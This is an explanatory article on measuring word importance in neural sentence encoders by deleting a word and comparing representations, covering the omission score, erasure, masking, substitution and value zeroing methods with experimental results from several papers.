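# Measuring word importance by deleting a word and comparing sentence representations

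## What the measure is and where it came from

An encoder is a neural network, or part of one, that turns a sentence of any length into a single vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. This vector is called a sentence representation or sentence embedding. Search systems compare these vectors to find related texts, and classifiers take them as input. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because each one depends on all the words in the sentence in a complicated way.

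To find out what the vector depends on, we can delete a word, encode the rest, and measure how much the vector changes. A large change means that the vector depends heavily on that word. Three researchers at Tilburg University introduced one such measure, the omission score, in 2016.

### How an encoder builds a sentence vector

A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time. It keeps a running vector, the hidden state, and updates it at every word. In the gated recurrent unit (GRU), the kind of recurrent network in the first omission-score experiments, the network computes a candidate state from the new word and the old state, and then blends candidate and old state dimension by dimension:

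new state = (1 − z) × old state + z × candidate

Here z is a number between 0 and 1 that the network also computes from the new word and the old state. The closer z is to 1, the more of the old content the candidate replaces. The state at the end of the sentence therefore depends on every word, and many systems use it as the sentence representation. Others combine the states from all steps. *Representations of language in a model of visually grounded speech signal* (Chrupała, Gelderloos and Alishahi, 2017) uses the last state in its text model and a weighted sum of the states at every time step in its speech model, with weights that the network learns.

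A transformer, the design behind most current encoders, processes all the words together. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. In each layer, an operation called attention recomputes every token's vector as a weighted mixture of information from the other tokens. The last layer still produces one vector per token, so a further step, called pooling, combines them into a single vector, for example by averaging them.

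Deleting a word affects recurrent networks and transformer encoders differently. In a recurrent network that reads left to right, deleting "black" from "the black dog is running" changes only the states after "the". In a transformer encoder, the vector for "the" can change too, because attention had mixed in information from "black".

### The procedure and the score

The procedure goes by the name leave-one-out, because each step removes one word from an otherwise intact sentence:

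1. Encode the full sentence, "the black dog is running", and keep its vector.
2. Delete one word, say "black", and encode "the dog is running".
3. Compute the distance between the two vectors and record it as the score of "black".
4. Put "black" back, delete another word, and continue until every word has a score.

Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, used this sentence as their example and defined the omission score of word i in sentence S as

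omission(i, S) = 1 − cos(h(S), h(S without word i))

where h(S) is the network's state at the symbol that marks the end of the sentence. The cosine of two vectors u and v is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so the score can run from 0 to 2. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full sentence has the vector (3, 4) and the shortened one (4, 3). The dot product is 24, both lengths are 5, the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 and the omission score is 0.04. If the second vector were (8, 6), twice as long, the score would still be 0.04. Only the angle counts.

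Kádár and colleagues pointed out that the measure applies not just to GRUs but to any network that maps expressions of varying length into one space of fixed dimension, and they named tree-structured and convolutional networks as candidates. The same formula has also been used with transformers. In *Context-Aware Search and Retrieval Under Token Erasure*, Ghasvarianjahromi, Barr and colleagues (2026) computed it with the encoder e5-large-v2 to decide which tokens of a search query a transmitter should repeat when the connection may lose some of them. They credited the formula to a 2023 paper on communications.

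A word's score depends on the sentence and the encoder. *Parameter-free Sentence Embedding via Orthogonal Basis* (2018) introduced GEM, a method that builds sentence vectors from weighted word vectors, and tested it by deleting "the" from "The student is reading a physics book". The cosine similarity between the original and shortened sentences was 0.998, an omission score of 0.002. The paper presented this as evidence that GEM is robust, though someone studying word importance could fairly take it as evidence that "the" hardly matters. However, GEM gives uninformative words smaller weights by construction (3.75 for "the" against 4.94 for "lower" in one example sentence), so the low score is at least partly due to GEM's design rather than to English.

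A sentence of n words needs n + 1 encodings, one for the intact sentence and one for each deletion, so "The black dog is running" needs six. This takes little computation for one sentence, but the image captions that the Tilburg group analysed contain about 260,000 words, and each word requires its own shortened caption. The computation grows faster when there are many outputs to explain. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) applies leave-one-out to chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. If every generated word is tested against every earlier one, the number of runs grows with the square of the text's length. The paper makes this growth linear by deleting only words of the prompt and measuring the effect on the whole response at once.

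### Two papers from 2016

In a February 2016 preprint, the Tilburg researchers studied a network with two GRU pathways that share word vectors. One pathway predicts features of an image from its caption, and the other predicts the next word of the caption. The researchers used the omission score to compare which words each pathway depends on.

Later that year, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) proposed a broader method in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They erased words, single dimensions of word vectors and single hidden units, and measured how much each erasure helped or harmed the network's decisions. They did this partly because they were dissatisfied with a technique that Li and Jurafsky had published with two colleagues in 2015, which used derivatives to measure how steeply the network's output changes with a tiny change to a word's vector. Li, Monroe and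 Jurafsky objected that this technique treats the decision score as a linear combination of the input features, which is not true of a deep network. Erasure doesn't need that assumption because it removes the word, dimension or unit completely and measures the effect directly.

Li's paper cites the Tilburg preprint. In the journal version, which kept the preprint's title, Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2017) describe Li's erasure paper as "an approach similar to ours" that came out while their own paper was under review. Both groups deleted words but measured different things afterwards, as Li's experiment on sentiment shows.

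### Deleting words from film reviews

The experiment used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains 11,855 sentences from film reviews, labeled on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Li and colleagues trained three networks to predict the label: a plain recurrent network, a long short-term memory network (LSTM) and a bidirectional LSTM. An LSTM, like a GRU, has gates that control what it retains, and a bidirectional LSTM processes the sentence in both directions. The three networks' accuracies on whole sentences were 45.3%, 50.1% and 52.6%, respectively.

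For each word the researchers computed the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Let the loss be −log P, where P is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Then

importance = (loss without the word − loss with it) / loss with it

If deleting a word lowers P from 0.9 to 0.5, the loss rises from 0.105 to 0.693 and the importance is about 5.6. (The printed equation subtracts in the opposite order, but in the paper's tables and discussion a positive value means that the deletion did harm.) To rank words, the researchers averaged the scores over all the test examples that contain the word. These were the top five for each network:

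| Network | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional LSTM | masterpiece (104) | sweetest (47) | dreadful (44) | stillborn (21) | pathetic (17) |
| LSTM | masterpiece (32) | dreadful (32) | sweetest (14) | pathetic (9.8) | flawless (7.8) |
| Plain recurrent network | pathetic (8.3) | dreadful (6.2) | brilliant (5.6) | ungainly (4.6) | smartest (4.4) |

Almost all of these words express praise or blame, as one would hope with a working sentiment classifier. Li and colleagues also concluded that the bidirectional LSTM is the most sensitive to such words and the plain network the least, and suggested that the gates are the reason. "Greatest" fits this pattern, scoring 9.5 in the bidirectional LSTM, 5.6 in the LSTM and 0.7 in the plain network. "Hated" doesn't quite fit, because it scores higher in the plain network (4.3) than in the LSTM (3.5).

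The comparison between networks calls for some caution because the formula divides by the original loss. A network that starts at P = 0.99 and falls to 0.5 gets a score of about 68, twelve times the score for a fall from 0.9 to 0.5. A more confident network can therefore get a much higher score without depending on the word differently. Words like "stillborn" and "ungainly" are also rare, so their averages probably come from very few sentences.

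Some scores were negative, meaning that the network did better without the word. The lowest for the bidirectional LSTM was −0.90, for "revelatory" in a negative review that calls a film flat but praises one performance. Scores cannot go below −1, because a deletion can at most remove the entire loss. A score of −0.90 would result, for example, if deleting the word raised P from 0.10 to about 0.79. "Skip" scored −0.83 in the recommendation "skip work to see it at the first opportunity". "Shame" scored −0.84 in a positive review, where it names an emotion the film evokes. In each case, a word that usually signals one sentiment appears in a sentence that expresses the other, and the network relied on the usual signal. Li and colleagues proposed using negative scores to find such errors. They then searched for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label, which is a different problem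 from scoring words one at a time.

### Movement of a vector and change of a decision

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) presents a general framework for such methods, built on three choices: how to remove a feature, which model behaviour to observe, and how to summarise the effect. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) fits 26 existing methods into this framework and notes that many researchers arrived at the removal principle somewhat independently. In this framework, the Tilburg score and Li's word score differ mainly in the behaviour they observe. Both delete words and measure the effect of each one separately, but Kádár and colleagues observed the sentence vector, while Li and colleagues observed the probability of a label.

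A representation-based score needs no task or label and works with any encoder and any sentence, so it is useful for encoders that serve many purposes. However, the score has no sign. A probability can only rise or fall, but a vector with hundreds of dimensions can move in many directions, and the cosine distance measures only how far it turns. The score therefore cannot distinguish a word that supports a conclusion from a word that counts against it.

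A decision-based score can show whether a word supports or opposes a chosen label. Li and colleagues used the correct label, so their score shows whether a word helps the network to be right. *AISA* (2026), a safety framework for highway construction, instead uses the class that the model predicts, and subtracts the probability of that class without the word from its probability with the word. A positive value means that the word supported the prediction, a negative value means that it opposed the prediction, and a value near zero means that the prediction did not depend on it. This method doesn't require the correct label, but its score doesn't show whether the word misled the model.

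A measure based on a model's output can ignore whether deleting a word raises or lowers a probability. Jiang and colleagues compared a language model's probabilities for the next word with and without an earlier word, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference between two probability distributions that is never negative. For whole responses, they used the absolute change in log-probability, reasoning that a change in either direction shows dependence on the word.

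The two kinds of score can disagree even on the same network. Suppose a classifier computes a label's score as w · h, a weighted sum of the dimensions of the sentence vector h. Deleting a word changes h by Δh, and so changes the label's score by w · Δh. A large Δh at right angles to w moves the vector a long way but leaves the label's score unchanged, while a small Δh along w may be enough to change the label. If the deletion shrinks h without changing its direction, the omission score is exactly zero even though the label's score changes. So neither a high nor a low omission score establishes whether a word influences a given decision.

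### Function words, grammatical roles and semantic function

The title of the Tilburg paper pairs linguistic form with function, and the word "function" has several meanings in this literature. Kádár and colleagues contrast content words with function words, and they also write of grammatical functions such as subject. Neither is the same as what a word contributes to the meaning of its sentence. The example sentence has all of them:

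| Word | Word class | Grammatical role | Contribution to the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | function word (determiner) | determiner of "dog" | presents the dog as identifiable |
| black | content word (adjective) | modifier of "dog" | narrows down which dog |
| dog | content word (noun) | subject of "running" | names the animal that runs |
| is | function word (auxiliary) | auxiliary of "running" | places the event in the present |
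| running | content word (main verb) | root, the head of the sentence | names the event |

A function word belongs to a class, such as the determiners or the prepositions, that mainly marks grammatical structure. A grammatical role is a relation within one sentence. "Dog" is a noun wherever it occurs, but it is the subject in "the dog is running" and the object in "she fed the dog". A word's semantic function is what it contributes to the sentence's meaning. Function words can contribute a great deal. For example, "not" is usually counted as a function word, and it reverses what a sentence claims.

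Deletion scores need not follow any of these distinctions. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, deleting "and" lowered the model's probability for "complete" as the next word from 14.4% to 8.5%, so "significant", at 12.1%, became the most likely next word, even though "and" supplied no evidence on the question the model was answering. The same pattern also appeared beyond this sentence. Of 150 words whose deletion had changed a prediction but which the model had classified as irrelevant, human annotators rated 87% superfluous to the reasoning step.

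A change that reverses a sentence's meaning can also move its vector less than a change that barely alters it. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a long sentence about grant funding, one with "may be available" and the other with "may very well be available". With the encoder SONAR, their cosine similarity is 0.96, while the similarity between one of the sentences and its negation is 0.98. Measured by cosine distance, negation moved the vector half as far as adding "very well" did (0.02 compared with 0.04). This single example doesn't establish how SONAR treats negation in general.

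## How a word is removed, and what is left in its place

An encoder cannot leave a position in a sentence empty, so a researcher who removes a word must either close the gap, as Kádár and colleagues did, or fill it. Other researchers have filled it with zeros, a placeholder token or another word. The choice can greatly change the removed word's importance score.

### What the encoder receives

These are five ways of removing "black" from "the black dog is running":

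| Method | What the encoder receives | Length and later positions | Attention in a transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "the dog is running" | one word shorter; later words move up | recomputed among the four remaining words |
| Zero vector | five positions, with zeros as the word vector of the second | unchanged | other tokens can still attend to the second position |
| Placeholder token | five positions, with a mask, unknown-word or padding token in the second | unchanged | other tokens attend to the placeholder |
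| Attention mask | the full sentence, with attention to "black" blocked | unchanged | the other words share the weight that "black" had |
| Substitution | "the brown dog is running", "the old dog is running" and so on | usually unchanged | recomputed with the new word |

In a recurrent network, deleting a word skips one update of the hidden state. If a zero vector replaces the word instead, the network still performs that update. A GRU, for example, computes a gate and a candidate from the old state, so the state changes even though no word has come in.

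Deleting a word in a transformer encoder changes the position number of every later word. If the researcher cuts the word from the text itself, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) must run again and may split a neighbouring word differently. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids both effects by leaving the text unchanged and blocking every token from attending to the removed one. It does this by changing the attention mask, a table that sets which tokens can draw information from which others. The removed token still has a vector in every layer, so an encoder that averages token vectors must also exclude it from the average.

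Each placeholder token that can replace a deleted word already has another use. Encoders such as BERT are trained to predict words hidden by the mask token from their context. The vector at a masked position therefore tends to contain a prediction of the missing word, which may restore part of the information the researcher removed. The unknown-word token stands for words outside the vocabulary. The padding token normally fills the unused places after a short text, where attention ignores it, so training gives an encoder few or no examples of it in the middle of a sentence.

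Words that the tokenizer splits into several pieces cause a further problem. If it splits "condescending" into three, deleting one piece leaves two fragments that may be meaningless. Replacing the word with three mask tokens keeps the input's length but reveals that the missing word was long, while a single mask token shortens the input. Some researchers score the pieces separately and then combine the scores. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi, 2024) uses the highest score among a word's pieces, which may differ from the effect of removing the whole word.

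### The out-of-distribution objection

Deleting a word can leave a sentence unlike any in the encoder's training data. The distance between the two vectors may then measure the effect of a broken sentence as well as the loss of the word.

*Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) describes an imaginary sentiment classifier that labels every ungrammatical input as negative. It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece" as positive. Deleting "masterpiece" leaves "It's a", which is ungrammatical, so the label changes to negative. Deleting any other word that the grammar requires has the same effect, whether or not it expresses an opinion. In a negative review, the same deletions change nothing because the label is already negative. Importance scores would then reflect how the classifier treats grammar, not the sentiment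 of individual words.

The omission score has a problem, which is that deleting a word damages some sentences more than others. Deleting "black" from "the black dog is running" leaves a normal sentence, but deleting "dog" gives "the black is running", and deleting "is" gives "the black dog running", which has no finite verb. English sentences can usually do without an adjective or an adverb, but they often need their determiners, auxiliaries and subjects. A difference in average scores between word classes may therefore partly reflect how often a deletion breaks the sentence. The encoder's training data also matters. An encoder trained on image captions has probably seen many phrases like "a black dog running on grass", so a missing auxiliary should be less unusual for it than for one trained on newspapers.

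Researchers disagree about why unusual inputs are a problem. Hooker and colleagues argued in 2019 that when a model does worse on such inputs, researchers can't tell whether the cause is the missing information or the strangeness of the input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this argument too weak. They write that there is no ambiguity for one trained model, because the researcher replaced some words and the output changed, and that a model trained on such inputs would be a different model.

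Hase and colleagues' own objection is that such scores mean something other than what people expect, which they call being "socially misaligned". People expect a word's importance score to reflect what the model learned from data about that word. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then measures each word's importance by replacing it with the mask token. Every score is then a comparison with the model's output for the mask token alone. The sentiment data never contained that token, so this output depends largely on factors such as the random starting weights and the training settings.

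The objection applies when people treat the omission score as evidence of what the encoder has learned about a word, which is how most people use importance scores. It has less force if they treat the score only as the distance between two encodings.

#### How much damage each method does

Hase and colleagues also measured the problem. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar encoder, on sentiment classification (SST-2, from the film reviews that Li and colleagues used) and on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, with ten random seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, using five methods. Each method removed the same tokens, so they attributed differences in accuracy to the method of removal.

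The attention mask and the mask token did the least damage. The largest gap between the better of the two and the third-best method ranged from 1.6 to 5.5 points, depending on the model and dataset. On SST-2, zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token for BERT, and deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than the attention mask for RoBERTa. Averaging the prediction over replacement words from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. This last result may have another cause, because replacement words carry their own content, some of which will point to the wrong label.

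The researchers then trained models on a normal and a shortened version of every input. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but raised accuracy on inputs with missing words by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between removal methods. It also changed the importance measurements. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short documents, removing the most important tokens that a random search could find lowered confidence by an average of 55.8 points in an ordinary model, but only 31.6 points in a model with the extra training. So a large part of the original effect seems to occur because the inputs are unfamiliar. The extra training may also have taught the model to rely on whatever words remain, which would be a real change in how it uses them.

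These experiments removed many tokens at once, while leave-one-out removes a single word. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, compared the two cases with BERT classifiers on film reviews (SST), on e-SNLI, which is SNLI with human explanations, and on MultiRC, which has questions about whole paragraphs. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points:

| Change to the input | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
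|---|---|---|---|
| One token deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| One token replaced with words from BERT | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| About half of the tokens deleted | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

Pham and colleagues concluded that deleting one word does so little harm that there is little need for more natural replacements. This is good evidence for classifiers, but it is not conclusive for sentence vectors, which can change a lot without changing the predicted label.

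#### Later results and remedies

More recent work confirms that the choice of removal method can reverse a conclusion. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, kept the 20% of tokens with the highest importance scores in an explanation, removed the rest and measured how much of the original prediction remained. They repeated this with 50 random sets of tokens of equal size and counted how many of these sets the explanation beat.

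For example, a model labels "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with probability 0.78, compared with 0.50 for an empty input. The explanation keeps "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words lowers the probability to 0.72, which preserves (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the increase over the empty input. Replacing them with random words from other texts lowers it to 0.61, which preserves only 39%. The explanation scores higher than 92% of randomly chosen sets of words to keep when the other words are deleted, but higher than only 68% when they are replaced.

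Replacing words with random ones instead of deleting them changed the verdict in 5 of 28 comparisons across seven language models and four tasks. The largest gap was for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where the explanation beat 86.4% of random sets under deletion and 42.6% under replacement. The median gap on short texts was 1.7 points. On long film reviews, the gap reversed direction for most models, probably because deleting four fifths of a review severely damages the text. Basu and Chakraborty did not use mask tokens with these models because models trained to predict the next word produce degenerate output when given mask tokens.

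Encoders pre-trained with mask tokens may no longer handle them properly after further training. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, point out that pre-training usually masks only 12% or 15% of the tokens, and that a model fine-tuned for a task has probably lost the ability to interpret the mask token. They therefore argue that masking one word at a time gives valid scores only if fine-tuning included masked inputs. Their method leaves half of each training batch intact and masks a random share of the tokens in the other half, anywhere from none to all. They applied it to RoBERTa on 16 datasets and used a statistical test to check that masked inputs were no longer out of distribution for the model. They found that importance measures based on masking became consistently more faithful.

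This works for someone building a model, but anyone who wants to understand an existing encoder would have to retrain it, and would then be studying a different encoder. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) proposes a remedy that needs less computation and leaves the model unchanged. Missingness bias is a systematic shift of predictions towards certain classes when parts of the input are missing. In one example, an image classifier correctly finds a brain tumour but changes its answer to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan are blacked out.

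To correct the bias, they multiply the model's class scores by a matrix and add a constant to each. They fit the matrix and constants on pairs of intact and incomplete inputs, so that the corrected prediction for the incomplete input matches the prediction for the intact one. They report that this consistently reduced the bias in medical images, tables and text. The text included exam questions for Llama 3.1 in which a placeholder string replaced up to 90% of the words. They conclude that the bias is often a superficial feature of the output.

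The result is encouraging, but the method needs class scores, which a sentence encoder doesn't produce. The fitting could also hide some of the missing words' importance, because it rewards the correction for restoring the original prediction even where those words were the reason for it.

Removing or replacing a word can make the input unnatural. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, notes that altered text may cause a large language model to refuse to answer, for reasons unrelated to the missing word. It adds that models can exploit patterns in synthetic replacements, for example by favouring text they generated themselves.

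### Replacing the word with likely alternatives

If the trouble is that deletion produces unlikely sentences, a natural reply is to produce likely ones. Harbecke and Alt use a language model to suggest words for the gap and compare the original prediction with the average prediction over the suggestions:

relevance(i) = f(S) − Σ p(w | S without word i) × f(S with w in place of word i)

Here f is the classifier's probability for a chosen label, p is the language model's probability for the word w in that context, and the sum is over all words w. In 2020, Kim and colleagues proposed nearly the same method, called input marginalization, which uses the difference between log-odds instead of probabilities.

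Harbecke and Alt give the example of a negative review from SST-2, "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending." Deleting "forced" hardly changes a RoBERTa classifier's prediction, since the rest of the review is still negative. Substitution gives the word a high score because some replacements change the prediction. Among 100 replacements drawn from BERT, "familiar" came up nine times, "warm" four times and "cold" three times. The probability of the negative label stayed at about 1 with "familiar" or "cold" but fell to 0.0007 with "warm". "Beautiful", "nice" and "wonderful" had effects similar to that of "warm".

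The two scores differ because deletion compares "forced" with nothing, while substitution compares it with words that could have taken its place. A high substitution score can therefore reflect the replacements as much as the original word. In this example, "warm" was enough to make the classifier label the review positive even though "condescending" was still in it, and the formula includes that effect in the importance of "forced".

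Harbecke and Alt correlated substitution and deletion scores within each sentence, then averaged the correlations over the development data for each of three tasks. The average was 0.60 for deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), 0.52 for sentiment (SST-2) and 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). When they compared substitution with the unknown-word token instead of deletion, the averages were 0.58, 0.47 and 0.21. Agreement is lowest where the label depends on grammar, as one would expect if deletion measures damage to the grammar. The correlations don't establish which method is right, and the researchers do not consider their experiments exhaustive. They also acknowledge that a language model sometimes produces ungrammatical substitutes, or grammatical ones that make no sense for the task.

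The same idea works with sentence vectors. A researcher can compute the cosine distance between the full sentence and each version with a replacement, and average the distances using the language model's probabilities as weights:

substitution score(i) = Σ p(w | S without word i) × [1 − cos(h(S), h(S with w in place of word i))]

This avoids the most obvious grammatical errors, since most replacements for "black" will be adjectives, but it also loses much of what deletion could reveal about syntax. If every replacement fills the same grammatical slot, the score measures how much the choice of word within that slot matters and can show little about how sensitive the encoder is to the slot itself.

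### Predictable words score near zero

Pham and colleagues object that substitution gives a low score to any word that the language model can guess. Let p be the probability that it gives to the original word. Putting the original word back changes nothing, so this part of the average contributes no difference. If g is the classifier's average probability for the other replacements, the relevance is

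f(S) − [p × f(S) + (1 − p) × g] = (1 − p) × (f(S) − g)

and since f(S) − g is at most 1, the relevance is at most 1 − p. For the version with sentence vectors, the limit is 2 × (1 − p), because a cosine distance is at most 2. In a sentence about hot air balloons, BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997 when the word is hidden. Its relevance can then be at most 0.0003, whatever the classifier does with it.

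Such words are common. When Pham and colleagues hid one token at a time, BERT's first choice was the original token 49% of the time on SST, 59% on e-SNLI and 65% on MultiRC. In these cases BERT gave the original token an average probability between 0.81 and 0.86, which limits the relevance of a typical guessed word to less than 0.2. To check that the problem affects real scores, they replaced the last layer of the classifiers with random weights, which should greatly change any score that depends on the classifier. On SST-2, deletion scores changed sign for 71% of the tokens, with an average absolute change of 0.46, and input marginalization scores changed sign for 62%, with an average absolute change of 0.31.

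Pham and colleagues include the original word in the average, along with the alternatives. They argue that when the original has a probability near 1, all the alternatives are implausible, so using only those would make the inputs unusual again.

They also explain why earlier results had favoured substitution. A common test of importance scores removes the highest-scoring words and measures how quickly the model's confidence falls, with a smaller area under the confidence curve counting as better. When the test deleted the words on SST-2, deletion scores did better than input marginalization (0.424 against 0.473). When the test replaced the words using BERT, input marginalization did better (0.492 against 0.507). Each test favoured the scores that used its own method of removal, so neither can show which method is better.

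A fairer test trains a new classifier on data without the highest-scoring words. If those words were important, the new classifier should do badly. In six such comparisons on SST-2, Pham and colleagues found one significant difference, and it favoured deletion. With 10% of the tokens deleted, accuracy fell to 74.6% when the tokens were chosen by deletion scores and to 76.2% when they were chosen by input marginalization. So they found no evidence that substitution improves on deletion for single words. When they used BERT with LIME, a method that removes many words at once, the explanations improved on such tests.

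A near-zero score for "hot" is reasonable if the researcher wants to know how much information the word adds for the model, which is how Harbecke and Alt describe relevance. "Hot" adds almost nothing when the context already implies it. But a model can still use a predictable word heavily, and the score is then wrong for a researcher who wants to know which words the model uses.

This matters for any comparison between content words and function words. Many function words are easy to guess, such as "is" in "the black dog is running", so substitution would tend to give them low scores with any encoder. Deletion may score them too high, since removing one often breaks the sentence.

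### Zeroing a value vector inside the network

Another approach leaves the input intact and intervenes inside the network. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduces value zeroing, which measures how much one token contributes to another's vector within a transformer layer.

In each layer, attention computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The match between the query of token i and the key of token j determines the weight aᵢⱼ, which is how much token i takes from token j. The value of token j, vⱼ, is the content that it takes. The result for token i is the weighted sum

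zᵢ = Σ aᵢⱼ × vⱼ

where the sum runs over all the tokens j and the weights for each i add up to 1. Layers usually do this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads. Value zeroing then has these steps:

1. Run the layer on the full sentence and keep the output vector of token i.
2. Replace the value vector of token j with zeros in every attention head. Leave all queries and keys as they are, so that the attention weights stay the same.
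3. Compute the output vector of token i again, including the rest of the layer: the connection that carries the token's earlier vector past the attention step, the feed-forward network and the normalisation.
4. Take the cosine distance between the two output vectors. This is the dependence of token i on token j in that layer.
5. Repeat for every pair of tokens and every layer.

Value zeroing leaves the queries and keys unchanged because removing a word from the input would alter them, which would change the attention between the remaining words. The new output would then reflect both the missing content and the changed attention. Blocking a word with an attention mask has a similar side effect. Suppose token i's attention weights on three words are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If a mask blocks the first word, the other two weights rise to 0.6 and 0.4, because the weights must add up to 1. If value zeroing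 removes the first word's content instead, the other two weights stay at 0.3 and 0.2.

#### The agreement experiment

The researchers tested the method on sentences where one word (the cue) determines the correct form of another (the target). They used five datasets from BLiMP, a collection of minimally different sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", the plural "pictures" requires "do", not "does". In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" rules out "herself". A third kind of item tests agreement between determiners and nouns, as in "these museums". The researchers hid the target and measured how much the vector at its position depended on the cue.

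Training used half of the 4,276 items, and the evaluation used the other 2,138. BERT chose the right form in 96% of cases before fine-tuning on the task and 99% afterwards. The cue is the only evidence for the right form, so a good measure should show that the masked position depends heavily on it.

In every layer, value zeroing gave the cue a larger share of the total score than the other measures of mixing between tokens did. Raw attention weights did worse than random scores. Gradient-based measures also highlighted the cue, but only in the early layers. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each layer to predict from the hidden word's vector whether the correct form was singular or plural. Layers where the classifier did better tended to have higher value zeroing scores for the cue, with a rank correlation of 0.65 before fine-tuning and 0.64 after. This supports the method,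 although BERT has only twelve layers to compare.

The agreement with input removal was much weaker. The researchers blanked out each input word in turn and measured how much the probability of the right form fell. Value zeroing scores, combined over all layers, had a rank correlation of 0.26 with these falls before fine-tuning and 0.31 after. These were the highest correlations of any measure compared, and the researchers take them as evidence that value zeroing is more faithful than the alternatives. But they also consider this kind of change to the input unreliable for studying how tokens mix. The low correlations may mean that value zeroing misses something, that blanking out words distorts the result, or that the two methods measure different things.

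#### From words to positions, and from vectors to predictions

Value zeroing removes the content at one position in one layer, rather than the word itself. By the middle layers, the vectors for "black" and "dog" each contain information from the other word. Zeroing the value of "black" there removes some of the information from "dog" and leaves information from "black" in other vectors. The method also measures changes in the vector of a single token, so using it for a sentence vector requires an extra step to combine the tokens and layers. It works only with transformers and was originally tested only on text encoders.

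Amirzadeh and colleagues later applied value zeroing to Wikipedia biographies in which several words indicate a person's gender. They found that BERT builds its vector for a pronoun that follows mainly from the first of these words, while GPT-2, a model that predicts the next word, relies mainly on the last.

They pointed out that such scores measure what enters a vector, but not whether the model uses it to predict the pronoun. To test this, they used value patching. They ran the model on a version of the text with every gendered word reversed, such as "actress" for "actor", and stored the value vectors. They then ran the original text, swapped in one stored vector at a time, and measured how much the probability of the correct pronoun fell. The results agreed with value zeroing for both models. Patching takes its replacement from a real sentence, which avoids using an all-zero value vector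 that may be unusual for the network. But the score covers only the difference between the two texts, in this case gender.

### Which question each method answers

| Method | Question that the score answers |
|---|---|
| Deletion | How much does the output change when both the word and its position are gone? |
| Zero vector or placeholder token | How much does the output change when this particular filler takes the word's place? |
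| Attention mask | How much does the output change when other tokens cannot draw on the word and give its share of attention to the rest? |
| Substitution | How much does the output differ from what the model produces with the words that usually appear in this context? |
| Value zeroing | How much does the content at the word's position contribute to another token's vector in one layer? |
| Value patching | How much does a prediction depend on one feature of the word, such as gender? |

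For the first four methods, the output can be a sentence vector or a prediction. A researcher who cannot choose between the methods can use more than one. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results for both deletion and replacement, and treating the gap between them as a measure of uncertainty. In their data, the two results were close for a Qwen model on e-SNLI (77.3% and 77.5%), so the verdict on that explanation did not depend on how words were removed. For omission scores, a similar check would be most useful for determiners and auxiliaries, because deleting them damages the sentence most and a language model is most likely to put the original word back.

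## Which vectors are compared, and what the distance registers

An omission score compares two sentence vectors, but many encoders have no single vector that obviously represents the sentence. With a transformer, a researcher must choose a layer, a pooling method and a distance measure. Each choice can change a word's score even when the encoder and the sentence stay the same.

### The choice of sentence vector

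Kádár and colleagues used the final hidden state, which tends to give more weight to the last words because their information goes through the fewest updates before the sentence ends.

BERT places a classification token in front of every text. During pre-training, this token's vector was used to predict whether one sentence followed another. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius (2025), in *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models*, review the evidence and report that without further training the vector represents sentences very poorly, no better than much older methods. Using it makes more sense after fine-tuning for classification, because the classifier then bases its decision on this vector.

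The most common choice is to average the last layer's token vectors. If every word had one fixed vector, "dog chased human" and "human chased dog" would have the same average. In a transformer, the two averages generally differ because attention makes each token's vector depend on word order.

| Sentence vector | How deleting a word changes it |
|---|---|
| Last hidden state | the network skips one update, and all later states change |
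| Classification token | its vector changes only through attention |
| Average of token vectors | the word's own vector drops out, and the other vectors shift |
| Weighted average | as with the average, but the word's own part depends on its weight |
| Maximum in each dimension | the word's own vector matters only where it had the highest value |

Weighted averages usually give frequent words less weight. Other researchers leave out the most frequent tokens and punctuation, and Stankevičius and Lukoševičius report that this considerably improves BERT's results on sentence-similarity tests. But leaving these tokens out also gives function words low omission scores by construction, as the weights in GEM did for "the".

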